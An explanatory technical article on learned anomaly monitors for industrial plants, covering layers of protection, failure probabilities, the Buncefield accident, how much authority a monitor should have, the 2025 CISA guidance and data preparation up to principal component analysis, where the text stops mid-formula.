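# Learned models that monitor industrial plants: operator alerts, human feedback and automatic shutdown

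## How a plant is protected, and what a learned monitor adds

Factories, refineries and utilities record thousands of sensor readings a minute, including temperature, pressure, flow, level and vibration. A learned monitor is a model fitted to those records. It forecasts how the process will behave, or scores how far current readings depart from normal, so that an operator or an automatic system can act before harm occurs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists this kind of anomaly detection among the uses of unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in unlabelled data. This approach suits industrial plants because their records cover years of normal operation and very few accidents.

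A learned monitor is usually added to a plant that already has several protections against the same hazards. Chemical plants arrange these in layers. A control system holds the process steady, an alarm alerts an operator when the process strays, an automatic shutdown acts if the operator does not, a relief valve lets out excess pressure, and walls around the equipment contain what escapes. Every layer sometimes fails, so a monitor's value depends on which failures it can make less common and whether it introduces new ones.

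### A reactor and its five layers

This example uses an invented plant with illustrative figures. Material flows continuously through a reactor and gives off heat as it reacts. Cooling water removes the heat and keeps the contents at 120 °C. An alarm sounds at 130 °C, an automatic shutdown starts at 140 °C, and at 150 °C the pressure is high enough to open a relief valve. Sensors send a reading every 30 seconds. About once in ten years the cooling fails and the contents warm by 2 °C a minute, so they reach the alarm temperature after 5 minutes, the shutdown temperature after 10 and the relief valve temperature after 15.

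The steady 2 °C rise is a simplification. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a runaway reaction by its accelerating rate. A real reactor that began to warm at this speed would warm faster between the alarm and shutdown temperatures than it did before the alarm.

Normal control comes first. A controller compares the measured temperature with the 120 °C target and opens or closes the cooling-water valve. It needs an accurate thermometer, a valve that moves and a supply of cold water. Companies install control systems mainly for economic reasons, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national regulator for safety at work. For safety purposes, HSE lets companies claim no better than one dangerous failure of the control system per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. It also asks risk assessors to treat a control-system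 failure as a possible start of an accident, rather than counting the system as a defence against one.

The next layer is an alarm and the operator who responds to it. A sensor must detect the problem, a sound or display must reach the operator, and the operator must know the right response and have the time and a working valve or button to carry it out. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred, while too many alarms at once will raise it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a company that claims an alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten to treat the alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system, a class of equipment that normally acts without a person.

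A safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. This automatic shutdown, of one piece of equipment or a whole plant, is called a trip. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, describes a pressure trip. A dedicated transmitter sends its reading to the logic, which compares it with a fixed "high-high" limit, set above the "high" limit that sounds the alarm. When the pressure passes the high-high limit, the logic commands a shutdown valve to close, often by switching a signal off. HSE notes that valves and other actuators are frequently the least reliable part of this chain. They may not move for years, so a seized valve looks the same as a working one until someone tests it.

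A relief valve needs neither a signal nor electricity, because the pressure pushes it open. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* sets out its other requirements. Nobody may isolate the valve from the vessel while the vessel is in use. The opening must be large enough and free of blockage, the discharge must go somewhere safe, and maintenance staff must regularly check the pressure at which the valve lifts. Sizing is especially hard for heat-producing reactions, because engineers often lack accurate physical data for the mixture. Some plants fit a bursting disc, a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure, in place of a valve or alongside it. A disc opens in milliseconds, while a valve can take more than a second, but a disc cannot close again.

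Containment limits the spread of material that has already escaped. A storage tank usually has a bund, a wall that forms a basin around it, with drains and kerbs further out. The basin has to hold the spilled liquid and the water that firefighters add, and withstand the heat of a fire.

### Demands, failure probabilities and time

Engineers compare protective layers using a few standard quantities. A demand is an occasion on which a protective function is needed, or, as AIChE also describes it, an opportunity to act, "and thus, to fail". A function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed. HSE uses PFD for functions with no more than one demand a year. The reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, well within that limit.

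Safety integrity levels (SILs) divide the required reliability into four bands. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give the range of average PFD for each:

| Level | Average PFD | Failures allowed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

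Process shutdowns are typically SIL 1 or SIL 2. Each level also has requirements for design, software, testing and maintenance, because the PFD calculation mainly covers random hardware faults, which do not include programming errors.

The reactor loses its cooling once in ten years. If the operator fails one time in ten, the trip has to act once in a hundred years. With an illustrative PFD of 0.01, the trip fails to act once in 10,000 years, which leaves the relief valve as the last defence for the vessel. These numbers hold only while people keep testing the equipment. HSE's rule of thumb is that the interval between tests should be about a tenth of the time between demands, or of the time between failures of the protective system. If a demand occurs every ten years, that means a test about every year.

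The other constraint is the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, follows the international standard IEC 61508 in defining this as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. For the reactor, it is 15 minutes if the event to avoid is the opening of the relief valve. The reactor takes 10 of those minutes to reach the trip's limit, so the response of the sensor, logic and valve and the slow cooling of the vessel must all fit into the last 5.

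The multiplication above is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip both read one thermometer, and on one demand in a hundred it is stuck at 120 °C. Neither layer then acts, even if the operator is alert and the trip's valve works. The relief valve becomes the last defence at least once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as before. AIChE calls two or more failures with a single origin a common cause failure. According to HSE, shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff can also link two systems.

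Full separation is expensive, so plants accept partial separation. Lundteigen describes sites where two shutdown systems close the same valve through separate solenoids (the electrically operated pilot valves that move it), which she counts as only partly independent. Under the stricter test in AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a layer is independent only if neither the event that starts the accident nor the action of any other layer can impair it.

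### Buncefield, 2005

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The fire burned for five days and more than 40 people were injured, though nobody died. The official account was written by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly enforce Britain's major-hazard rules. *Buncefield* traces the failure through almost every layer of protection.

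Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres. It began to fill with petrol from a pipeline at 18:50 on the Saturday, and an automatic gauge showed the rising level on a screen in the control room. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and its reading stayed flat while the tank kept filling. The gauge had three alarms, set at successively higher levels, but all three depended on that reading, so none could sound.

A high-level switch sat above them, independent of the gauge, and was meant to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm. It had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold level. With the lever down, the switch could not work. The contractor's staff seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and installed the switch without it, and nobody at the depot knew that the switch needed it. By 05:37 petrol was pouring from the vents in the tank roof. More than 250,000 litres had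 escaped by 06:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm. The vapour cloud exploded almost at once, probably because the firewater pump made a spark as it started.

The outer layers also failed. Several bund walls leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. An emergency stop button on the operators' screen did nothing because nobody had ever connected it.

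The tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. That is a long process safety time, but the operators had no way of knowing that they were using it up. Their one screen could show only one tank in full, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They also could not see the flow rate in the pipeline, so they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Under pressure for storage space, supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to control filling, although the alarms were meant for when normal control failed, and they sometimes let the level rise past them.

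There had been warnings about the gauge too, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, which had also installed the switch. They did not always log the fault. The COMAH Competent Authority found that managers never considered the unreliable gauge and the often inoperable switch together, although each device's faults made the site more dependent on the other. HSE and the Environment Agency secured convictions against five companies, with combined fines and costs of almost £10 million, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

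Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level reading disagreed with the filling data, a check that is directly relevant to learned monitors. At 550 cubic metres an hour, a tank gains about 1.4 million litres in two and a half hours, nearly a quarter of Tank 912's capacity. The level cannot stay flat during such a delivery, even if the reading itself is an acceptable value. The investigators thought such an alarm might have alerted the supervisors to the stuck gauge before the tank overfilled.

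### From a fixed limit to a learned pattern

A fixed limit applies to one reading at a time. An engineer can write it down, test it and explain it to an operator in a sentence. But each reading can stay within its own limits while the combination makes no sense. An engineer can also write a rule that compares two readings, such as the check that Buncefield lacked. HSE recommends a similar comparison between the trip sensor and the sensor used for normal control. Hundreds of sensors, though, form tens of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to write a rule for each. A learned monitor estimates from the plant's records how the readings usually move together.

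The reactor temperature sometimes reaches 123 °C when the feed surges, and the cooling valve is often 80% open on hot days. Neither reading is unusual, so an alarm on either would often sound during normal operation. But years of records contain no case in which the temperature was 123 °C and still rising while the valve was 80% open and the feed was steady, because that much cooling water should lower the temperature. A model might predict 119 °C from the valve position and the feed. The difference between the measured and predicted values, here 4 °C, is called the residual.

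If valve position is plotted against temperature, the fixed upper and lower limits on each form a rectangle. For a given feed, normal operation fills only a narrow band inside it, so a point in an empty corner of the rectangle can be within every limit and still be far from normal operation.

Suppose the monitor flags the loss of cooling after three readings, or 1.5 minutes. The contents are then at 123 °C.

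| Minutes after cooling fails | Temperature | Event | Minutes left before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 °C | Cooling fails | 10 |
| 1.5 | 123 °C | Learned monitor flags it | 8.5 |
| 5 | 130 °C | Alarm sounds | 5 |
| 10 | 140 °C | Trip | 0 |
| 15 | 150 °C | Relief valve opens | – |

*Illustrative figures.*

The operator gains 3.5 minutes, which may be enough to start a standby pump and avoid a shutdown. But this comparison overstates the monitor's advantage, because a plain low-flow alarm would detect a stopped pump within one or two readings. HSE advises plants that run heat-producing reactions to detect failures as directly as possible, and gives cooling-water flow as an example of what to measure. A plant considering a learned monitor should first check whether another ordinary alarm would catch the same fault. The case for a learned monitor is stronger for faults that no single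 reading reveals, such as slow fouling of cooling surfaces, a flow meter stuck at a normal value, or a mixture that reacts slightly faster than it should.

The extra minutes do not make the monitor an extra layer of protection. If it reads the control system's sensors and alerts the same operator as the alarm, it shares parts with both. Even if the alarm and the monitor each fail one time in ten, we can't multiply the two rates to get one in a hundred, because an operator who is away from the desk misses both warnings. A monitor is also limited to the measurements it receives. At Buncefield the control room had no flow reading for the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, so a model there could not have compared level with flow. It could still have learned that level readings do not stay constant in the middle of a delivery. But someone would have had to act on the alert, and the tank's level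 gauge had already visibly failed 14 times without a lasting repair.

### Machines in a factory

The danger from a factory machine is usually its motion, and the person at risk is often within arm's reach. Guards keep hands away from moving parts, an interlock cuts the power when someone opens a guard, and an emergency stop lets anyone nearby halt the machine. Many machines stop within seconds and are safe once they are still. A chemical reactor, however, can keep heating up after its feed stops, because the material inside is still reacting.

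Demands are far more frequent too. A worker may open a guard many times in a shift, so engineers rate the interlock by dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand. Protection is also harder to separate from normal control. Lundteigen points out that in machinery, as in railway signalling, a fault in normal operation can remove the protection at once, so designers build the whole control system to safety standards. A learned monitor that can change the settings of such a controller is therefore part of the safety function.

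Learned monitors fit most easily into vibration monitoring. A fixed limit shuts down a turbine or compressor when it vibrates violently. Below that limit, the vibration record can show a bearing wearing out weeks before it fails, and a monitor that detects the change gives the maintenance crew time to order a replacement.

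## Deciding what the monitor is allowed to do

The company that installs a monitor decides what the monitor can do with its anomaly score, which measures how far current readings depart from normal. The monitor could use the score to prompt a maintenance crew to order a bearing, which gives it little power over the plant. It could also use the same score to sound an alarm in the control room or shut the plant down. The company's choice determines how much damage an error can do and how much proof the company needs before allowing that use.

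### Six levels of authority

A monitor can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. The consequences of either error depend on what the monitor is allowed to do and who has time to correct the error.

| Authority | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Who can catch the error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule maintenance | A part breaks before its next inspection | The crew replaces a sound part | A technician, over days or weeks |
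| Advise an engineer | A slow fault goes on wasting energy or product | A few hours of the engineer's time | The engineer, over hours or days |
| Raise an operator alarm | The operator learns of the fault later, from an ordinary alarm | A distraction, and less trust in the next alert | The operator, within minutes |
| Recommend an action | As for an alarm, and the operator may take silence as reassurance | The operator makes a needless or harmful change | The operator, if there is time to check the advice |
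| Act unless vetoed | An operator who expects automatic action starts late | The monitor disturbs a healthy process | The operator, until the veto period ends |
| Trip the plant | The hazard grows until another layer acts | Lost production and a restart | The remaining layers can catch a miss, but nobody can catch a false trip |

Faults that a maintenance monitor misses do little harm only while the plant keeps up its older routines. If the crew still inspects every bearing twice a year, a missed bearing fault leaves the plant no worse off than before it had the monitor, but the same miss can wreck a compressor once the company has cancelled those inspections.

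A recommendation can do harm that a plain alarm can't, because it may name the wrong remedy. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads too high and the monitor recommends more cooling water. The contents were already at the right temperature, so the extra water makes them too cold. They react more slowly, and unreacted material builds up in the vessel. When the temperature recovers, that material can react all at once. If the monitor had reported only that the temperature looked wrong for the valve position, the operator would have had more reason to check the thermometer.

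If the operator is away from the desk, an alarm leads to no action, but an action that goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it will still happen. Suppose the reactor's monitor raises ten false alarms a year, while the cooling fails once in ten years. Over a decade, operators would be interrupted by 100 false alarms. If the monitor could cut off the feed unless someone objected, and operators failed to object one time in ten (borrowing HSE's typical figure for alarm response), the reactor would lose its feed needlessly about ten times. A monitor that tripped the plant directly would cause 100 spurious trips (trips with no hazard present) for one real cooling failure.

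Each unnecessary automatic shutdown can be expensive. When a reactor shuts down automatically at a nuclear plant run by the French electricity company EDF, the plant loses generation, its restart is delayed and specialist teams have to work on site, according to Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026), in *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*.

### Choosing for the reactor

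The reactor's main hazard is overheating after a loss of cooling. Five layers already protect against it, and the trip acts 10 minutes into the 15-minute process safety time.

Slow fouling of the cooling surfaces is the easiest case. It develops over weeks, so an engineer can compare the monitor's advice with the cleaning records and the temperature of the water supply before booking a crew. If the monitor misses fouling, the harm is small as long as the crew also cleans on a fixed schedule.

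A sudden loss of cooling leaves much less time for checking. In the illustrative timeline, the monitor flags the fault after 1.5 minutes and the ordinary alarm sounds after 5. Suppose the operator takes 4 minutes to notice the warning, diagnose the problem and start the standby pump. With the monitor's alert, the pump starts when the contents are at 131 °C. With the ordinary alarm alone, it starts at 138 °C, one minute before the trip. The earlier start is worthwhile, though a low-flow alarm on the cooling water would provide it too.

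Giving the monitor more authority helps less than it seems to. A recommendation to start the standby pump might save a minute of diagnosis, but the operator should still check the water flow before starting it. If the monitor may cut the feed after a two-minute veto period, that period ends 3.5 minutes into the fault, before the ordinary alarm has sounded. The operator would have to decide whether to veto the cut based almost entirely on the monitor's evidence.

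A monitor allowed to trip the reactor could shut it down 8.5 minutes earlier than the existing trip. The extra time would matter if the real reaction accelerated so fast that the last 5 minutes were too short. But in that case an engineer could lower the fixed temperature limit or add a trip on low water flow, both of which are easier to test than a model. If a company does let a monitor trip the plant, the monitor should only be able to add shutdowns, never block one.

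For this reactor, then, advice on fouling is a sensible start, with an operator alert as a possible second step.

### Claiming credit for the monitor

The company also has to decide whether to claim any risk reduction for the monitor in its hazard analysis. Many plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An engineer multiplies the frequency of the event that starts an accident by each protection layer's probability of failing on demand, then compares the result with the company's target. A layer receives credit if its failure probability is included in this calculation.

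By the reactor's figures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 a year), the relief valve is the last defence once in 10,000 years. If that is exactly the company's target, the plant meets it without the monitor, and the calculation would be the same even if the monitor missed every fault. The company then has to show only that the monitor does not weaken the layers that do receive credit. The monitor should be able to read data but not change a controller's settings, and its false alarms should not overwhelm the operator who must answer the ordinary alarm. A trial on the running plant can show separately whether the monitor is useful.

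Suppose a manager wants to save money by testing the trip every ten years instead of every year. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the usual approximation for equipment: the average PFD equals the rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the time between tests. With 0.02 hidden failures a year, testing every year gives a PFD of 0.01, and testing every ten years gives 0.1. The manager offsets the increase by assuming that the monitor reduces the risk tenfold, so the relief valve is still calculated to be the last defence once in 10,000 years. But the monitor and the alarm rely on the same operator, so the monitor may not provide that reduction, and the relief valve could be the last defence once in 1,000 years.

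Proving that factor of ten from experience alone would be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor and operator fail no more than one time in ten, the company would need them to handle 29 real cooling failures in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. At one cooling failure every ten years, that would take 290 years. Engineers can pool records from many similar valves, but a model fitted to one reactor has no similar models to pool records from.

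The rules for credit are also hard for a learned monitor to meet. Chambers, who worked at HSE's laboratory and helped assess the LOPA studies that British fuel depots submitted after Buncefield, lists three. A layer must be independent of the starting event and of every other layer. It must prevent the accident by itself, through the whole sequence of "detect – think – do". The company must also have documents to prove both. Chambers says HSE would refuse credit if the operator relied on the control system's sensor and display, operated a valve belonging to another layer, or had other demands on their time. A typical control-room monitor would probably face all three objections.

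Engineers often get this wrong even with simple equipment. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes problems in the depots' studies. Some companies claimed that operators erred only once in a thousand tasks, but HSE's specialists considered that rate very low and said it needed strong evidence. One engineer did not know where the company's error figures came from, only that it had always used them. The paper also explains that a company cannot credit a tank gauge's high-level alarm as protection against an accident that starts when that gauge fails. Similarly, if a stuck thermometer causes the reactor to overheat, a company cannot credit a monitor that depends on that thermometer as protection against that accident, even if the monitor could detect a stopped pump.

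Companies cannot avoid these limits by calling the monitor a separate part of the control system. Chambers and Pearson show that the standard's performance limit applies to the whole control function by adding up the dangerous failure rates of a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. Chambers notes that a company that counts normal control as a protective layer may claim only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten.

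HSE makes a similar division among alarms. An alarm for equipment reliability or, in most plants, product quality is a general alarm. Once a company credits an alarm with protecting against a major accident, it becomes a "highly managed alarm", with extra requirements for documentation, training, maintenance and testing. The credited function includes everything from the sensor to the valve that the operator moves, so a model's score measures only part of it. The fouling monitor could be installed as a general alarm, but a monitor credited with preventing overheating would have to be a highly managed one.

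### How people come to rely on it

People can still depend on the monitor when the hazard analysis leaves it out. The COMAH Competent Authority attributed the Buncefield supervisor's lack of warning partly to a "practice of working to alarms". Although independent auditors had examined the depot's management systems for filling tanks, the systems were deficient and staff did not properly follow them.

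Plant staff could come to rely more on the reactor's monitor through several reasonable decisions. After two quiet years, an operator might stop checking the cooling trend every hour. An engineer might replace the six-monthly cleaning with cleaning when the monitor indicates it is needed. During a review of nuisance alarms, someone might delete the low-flow alarm because the monitor always sounds first. The hazard analysis would still take no credit for the monitor, but a fault it missed could now have consequences that it wouldn't have had when the monitor was installed.

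Relying on the monitor can leave the plant less safe than before. Suppose operators grow used to its alerts and, when it misses a fault, fail to respond to the ordinary alarm one time in five instead of one in ten. The trip then has to act twice as often for those faults. One practical defence is to treat any proposal to drop an alarm, an inspection or a test because of the monitor as a claim for credit, and to demand the same proof. Another is to switch the monitor off for an occasional shift and check whether the operators can still manage without it.

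### The joint guidance of December 2025

Government advice on these decisions is recent. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven other bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and does not replace existing law.

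The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that arranges a plant's equipment and networks in levels. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, which cover sensors and valves, local controllers, control-room displays and site-wide records. Large language models (LLMs) typically work on the business networks at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant.

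A company has to specify what a model may do as well as where it runs, because the model's level in this hierarchy does not determine its authority. The examples for level 2 include a model that alerts operators to early signs of equipment trouble, and those for level 3 include maintenance predictions and recommendations. At level 1, though, some local controllers already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state.

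Several of the risks that CISA and its partners list apply to monitors. False alarms can stop production unnecessarily, distract operators and lead to human error. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as the plant changes and new data stop resembling the training data. Operators who depend on AI can miss a danger that the AI fails to detect, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

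Their firmest statement on safety decisions is in the same list of risks, under reliability. They write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is unclear which kinds of AI the second statement covers. One reason they give, that AI can invent plausible but false information, applies mainly to LLMs, but their concern about independent critical decisions covers AI in general. The statement is therefore weak support for banning every predictive model from safety decisions, and equally weak support for letting one trip a plant.

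The guidance's section on oversight and failsafe design contains no equivalent prohibition, but it starts from the principle that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points at which a person must intervene. They also tell companies to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. With the illustrative figures above, the reactor's monitor would produce 100 false alarms for each real cooling failure, which is a strong argument against giving it authority to trip the reactor.

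In one sentence, however, the agencies write that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as plants gain experience. They set no standard of evidence for that shift, so a company could not use the sentence to justify replacing the reactor's 140 °C limit.

CISA and its partners want AI systems to "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. They advise companies to update their safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it, and to set performance thresholds for returning to conventional systems. The reactor display should show clearly when the monitor has stopped working, because otherwise a failed monitor looks the same as one that has detected no problems. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it,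 which is the kind of separation an uncredited monitor needs.

### What companies have installed

Company reports often group monitoring, optimisation and control under "AI". An optimiser searches for cheaper or more productive settings, and a controller changes the settings itself. Good results from an optimiser are weak evidence that a monitor would detect a fault.

The largest monitoring programme documented here has modest authority. The Norwegian energy company Equinor (2026) reports that it monitors more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors to predict failures and maintenance needs. It says it mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on its operational data. Equinor credits the programme with $120 million in value since 2020, but this is the company's own figure, and its announcement contains no count of missed failures or false warnings.

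EDF's experience shows why a company might hesitate to let a monitor shut down a plant. At the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France, leaves and other debris can clog the filters on the cooling-water intake and force a shutdown. Parrino and colleagues ran 29 anomaly detectors on hourly data from 1996 to 2021, which included 20 such events grouped in six periods. Most detectors found the obvious clusters but rarely caught isolated events. Many also raised the same false alarms, two of which coincided with planned shutdowns of one reactor. If such a detector had been able to trip the whole site, a false alarm during planned work on one reactor could have shut down the other three. EDF has not put any of the 29 into operation.

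Evonik Oxeno's optimisation software recommends how to run a plant, but operators make the final decision. In November 2026 Evonik described its use at chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. A dashboard uses these models to show operators an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions. The company says that steam use per unit fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8% in the first applications. These figures don't measure how well the software detects faults. An optimiser can make monitoring harder, because it moves the plant to settings that may be rare in the older records from which the monitor learned what is normal.

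Vendors sometimes advertise much greater authority. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International. A buyer would still need to know which valves such software can move without approval, because the word "autonomous" doesn't specify that. Rob McGreevy, product chief at the industrial software company AVEVA, is more cautious. In MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which AVEVA sponsored, he expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks.

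Norway's offshore industry uses automation that controls equipment, although the documented cases are not evidence about learned models. After an audit in 2022, the safety regulator Havtil ordered Equinor to write criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, an automated drilling control system that five facilities were already using. In December 2025, Havtil ordered Equinor to show through a formal qualification that Novos could meet the regulations before any more facilities used it, and set a deadline of 1 June 2026. In February 2026, Havtil issued an order to another oil company, Vår Energi, after auditing how the company assessed and qualified automated drilling.

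Havtil audited the control room at Equinor's Johan Sverdrup field and found serious breaches of the rules on alarm systems. A 2023 finding about poor follow-up of those systems was still unresolved. The audit also criticised the company's evaluation of an automated startup function. A learned monitor that sends alerts to a control room depends on operators who may already have too many alarms to answer, so a company should fix its existing alarm system before adding another source of alerts.

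## Turning sensor readings into a forecast and an anomaly score

The reactor's monitor is trained on a table with a column for each sensor or valve position and a row of readings for every 30 seconds. A year of operation fills about a million rows. The model learns about normal operation only from this table, so mistakes in it later cause false alarms or missed faults.

### Preparing the records

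Different computers often record different columns, and their clocks show different times. Suppose the feed recorder's clock is two minutes behind, and the cooling valve responds to a feed surge within one minute. In the table the response seems to take three minutes, and the model learns the wrong delay. Engineers can measure the offset by comparing the times that both computers recorded for the same event, such as a shutdown.

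Sensors also report at different intervals, so the table needs a common time step. *GenAutoML* (2026) describes software that builds time-series models automatically. The software uses the most common interval in the data as the time step, and it fills a missing value with an earlier reading only if that reading is recent enough. Without this limit, if a thermometer failed on Friday, the table would repeat its last reading all weekend.

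Filling a gap in sensor readings with a straight line is risky because the line depends on the first reading after the gap, which a live monitor does not have yet. For this reason, the software in *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (2025), written for fusion-energy data, lets engineers fill gaps using only past values. *GenAutoML* allows straight-line filling only in the training data. This keeps future values out of the test, but it makes the training data smoother than the data the monitor will receive in service.

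The historian, the database that stores a plant's readings, may have altered them before anyone planned to build a monitor. Many historians save space by ignoring small changes. GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression* describes a deadband, a range around the last reported value. The software passes on a new reading only if it falls outside this range. If the reactor's temperature fluctuates by 0.4 °C but stays within the deadband, the record shows a flat line. The trade magazine Control Global also describes this effect.

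Swinging-door compression is a cleverer method with similar drawbacks. The software saves one reading and draws two lines from points slightly above and below it, like a pair of doors, so that every later reading falls between them. When a new reading would force the doors wider than parallel, the software saves the reading before it and starts again. Anyone who opens the record later sees straight lines between the saved points. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested this on three flow records from BP plants. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the mean slightly, but even a small shift could suggest a leak that did not exist. Two of the records also began to show false signs of non-linear behaviour once they were compressed more than threefold. In an archive from another company, the most heavily compressed record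 kept only about one reading in 94, and nobody could recover the original data.

*The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib et al., 2025) reports that compression understated the standard deviation of a simulated signal by 8%, and that aggressive settings hid 35% of short anomalies. Some of the paper's models predicted the compressed temperatures better than the raw ones, but this doesn't justify compression, because the straight lines it produces are easy to predict. A monitor trained on compressed data will flag ordinary noise, because live sensors vary more than its training data. If the archive is badly compressed, the plant may have to switch off compression for the affected sensors and collect new data for some months.

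Maintenance can put misleading readings in the training data. A reactor's thermometer may read 20 °C during calibration while the plant is at full production, and a model trained on those rows will treat the combination as normal. Maintenance logs help identify these periods but are often incomplete. *Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (2024) describes a pilot plant where researchers recognised cleaning periods from the pressure readings instead. Their predictions were best when they interpolated only the quantity they wanted to predict across those periods and left the other readings unchanged.

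The engineer must then decide how to treat the plant's operating regimes, such as startup, steady production and a change of product. One option is to build a separate model for each regime. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) calculates separate statistics and limits for each mode. A single model for all regimes is simpler and needs no rule for switching, but it accepts a wider range of readings as normal, so it is more likely to miss a fault. Separate models don't cover the transitions between regimes unless those get their own models, and a startup may happen only a few times a year, which leaves little data for training.

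The last step is to set some data aside for testing. *GenAutoML* uses the first 70% of the record for training, the next 10% for adjusting the model and the final 20% for the test. With 20 months of reactor data, that gives 14 months, 2 months and 4 months. Splitting the record by time matters because neighbouring readings are nearly identical. With a reading every 30 seconds, a half-hour window holds 60 readings and shares 59 of them with the next window. If software assigns windows to training and test at random, the test mostly measures whether the model can recognise data it has already processed. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) avoids the overlap by dividing the raw signal into continuous blocks, assigning each block to training or test, and only then cutting windows.

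Future information can also leak into the model through statistics calculated while preparing the data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), on bearing faults, warns against using the whole dataset to calculate means, ranges or replacements for missing values. If the reactor ran hot during the test months, including them raises the mean temperature, and training data scaled with that mean will reflect the later heat.

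### Why most monitors learn only normal operation

The reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, so 20 months of records will probably contain no example of a failure. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026) reports that industrial records in general contain few abnormal events, often with incomplete notes, and that safety, regulation and cost generally rule out causing faults on purpose. Engineers can simulate faults, but a simulator reproduces only the effects that someone programmed into it. In preliminary tests reported in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025), methods that had done very well on simulated data did very poorly on a real laboratory plant.

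Most monitors learn what normal operation looks like and score how far new readings depart from it. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) groups the neural-network methods by how they compute the score. Reconstruction methods compress the readings, rebuild them and measure how much the result differs from the original. Forecasting methods compare predicted readings with the actual ones. Generative methods learn to produce realistic data, and one-class methods draw a boundary around the normal samples.

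All of these scores measure how unusual the plant's state is, not how dangerous it is. A harmless switch to a new product can produce a higher score than a failing pump. If the cooling surfaces were already fouled when the training data began, the model will treat fouled surfaces as normal.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns in which readings normally vary together. The engineer first standardises each reading by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that +1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above average. PCA then forms components, which are weighted sums of the standardised readings. The value of a component at one moment is its score, *t*, and the variance of that score over normal data is λ. If the engineer keeps *k* components, Hotelling's T² is:

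T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

The division by λ makes a large movement cheap where the plant often moves and expensive where it rarely does. The kept components also allow an approximate rebuilding of each standardised reading *z*, written *ẑ*. The squared prediction error (SPE) adds up what the rebuilding missed across all *n* sensors:

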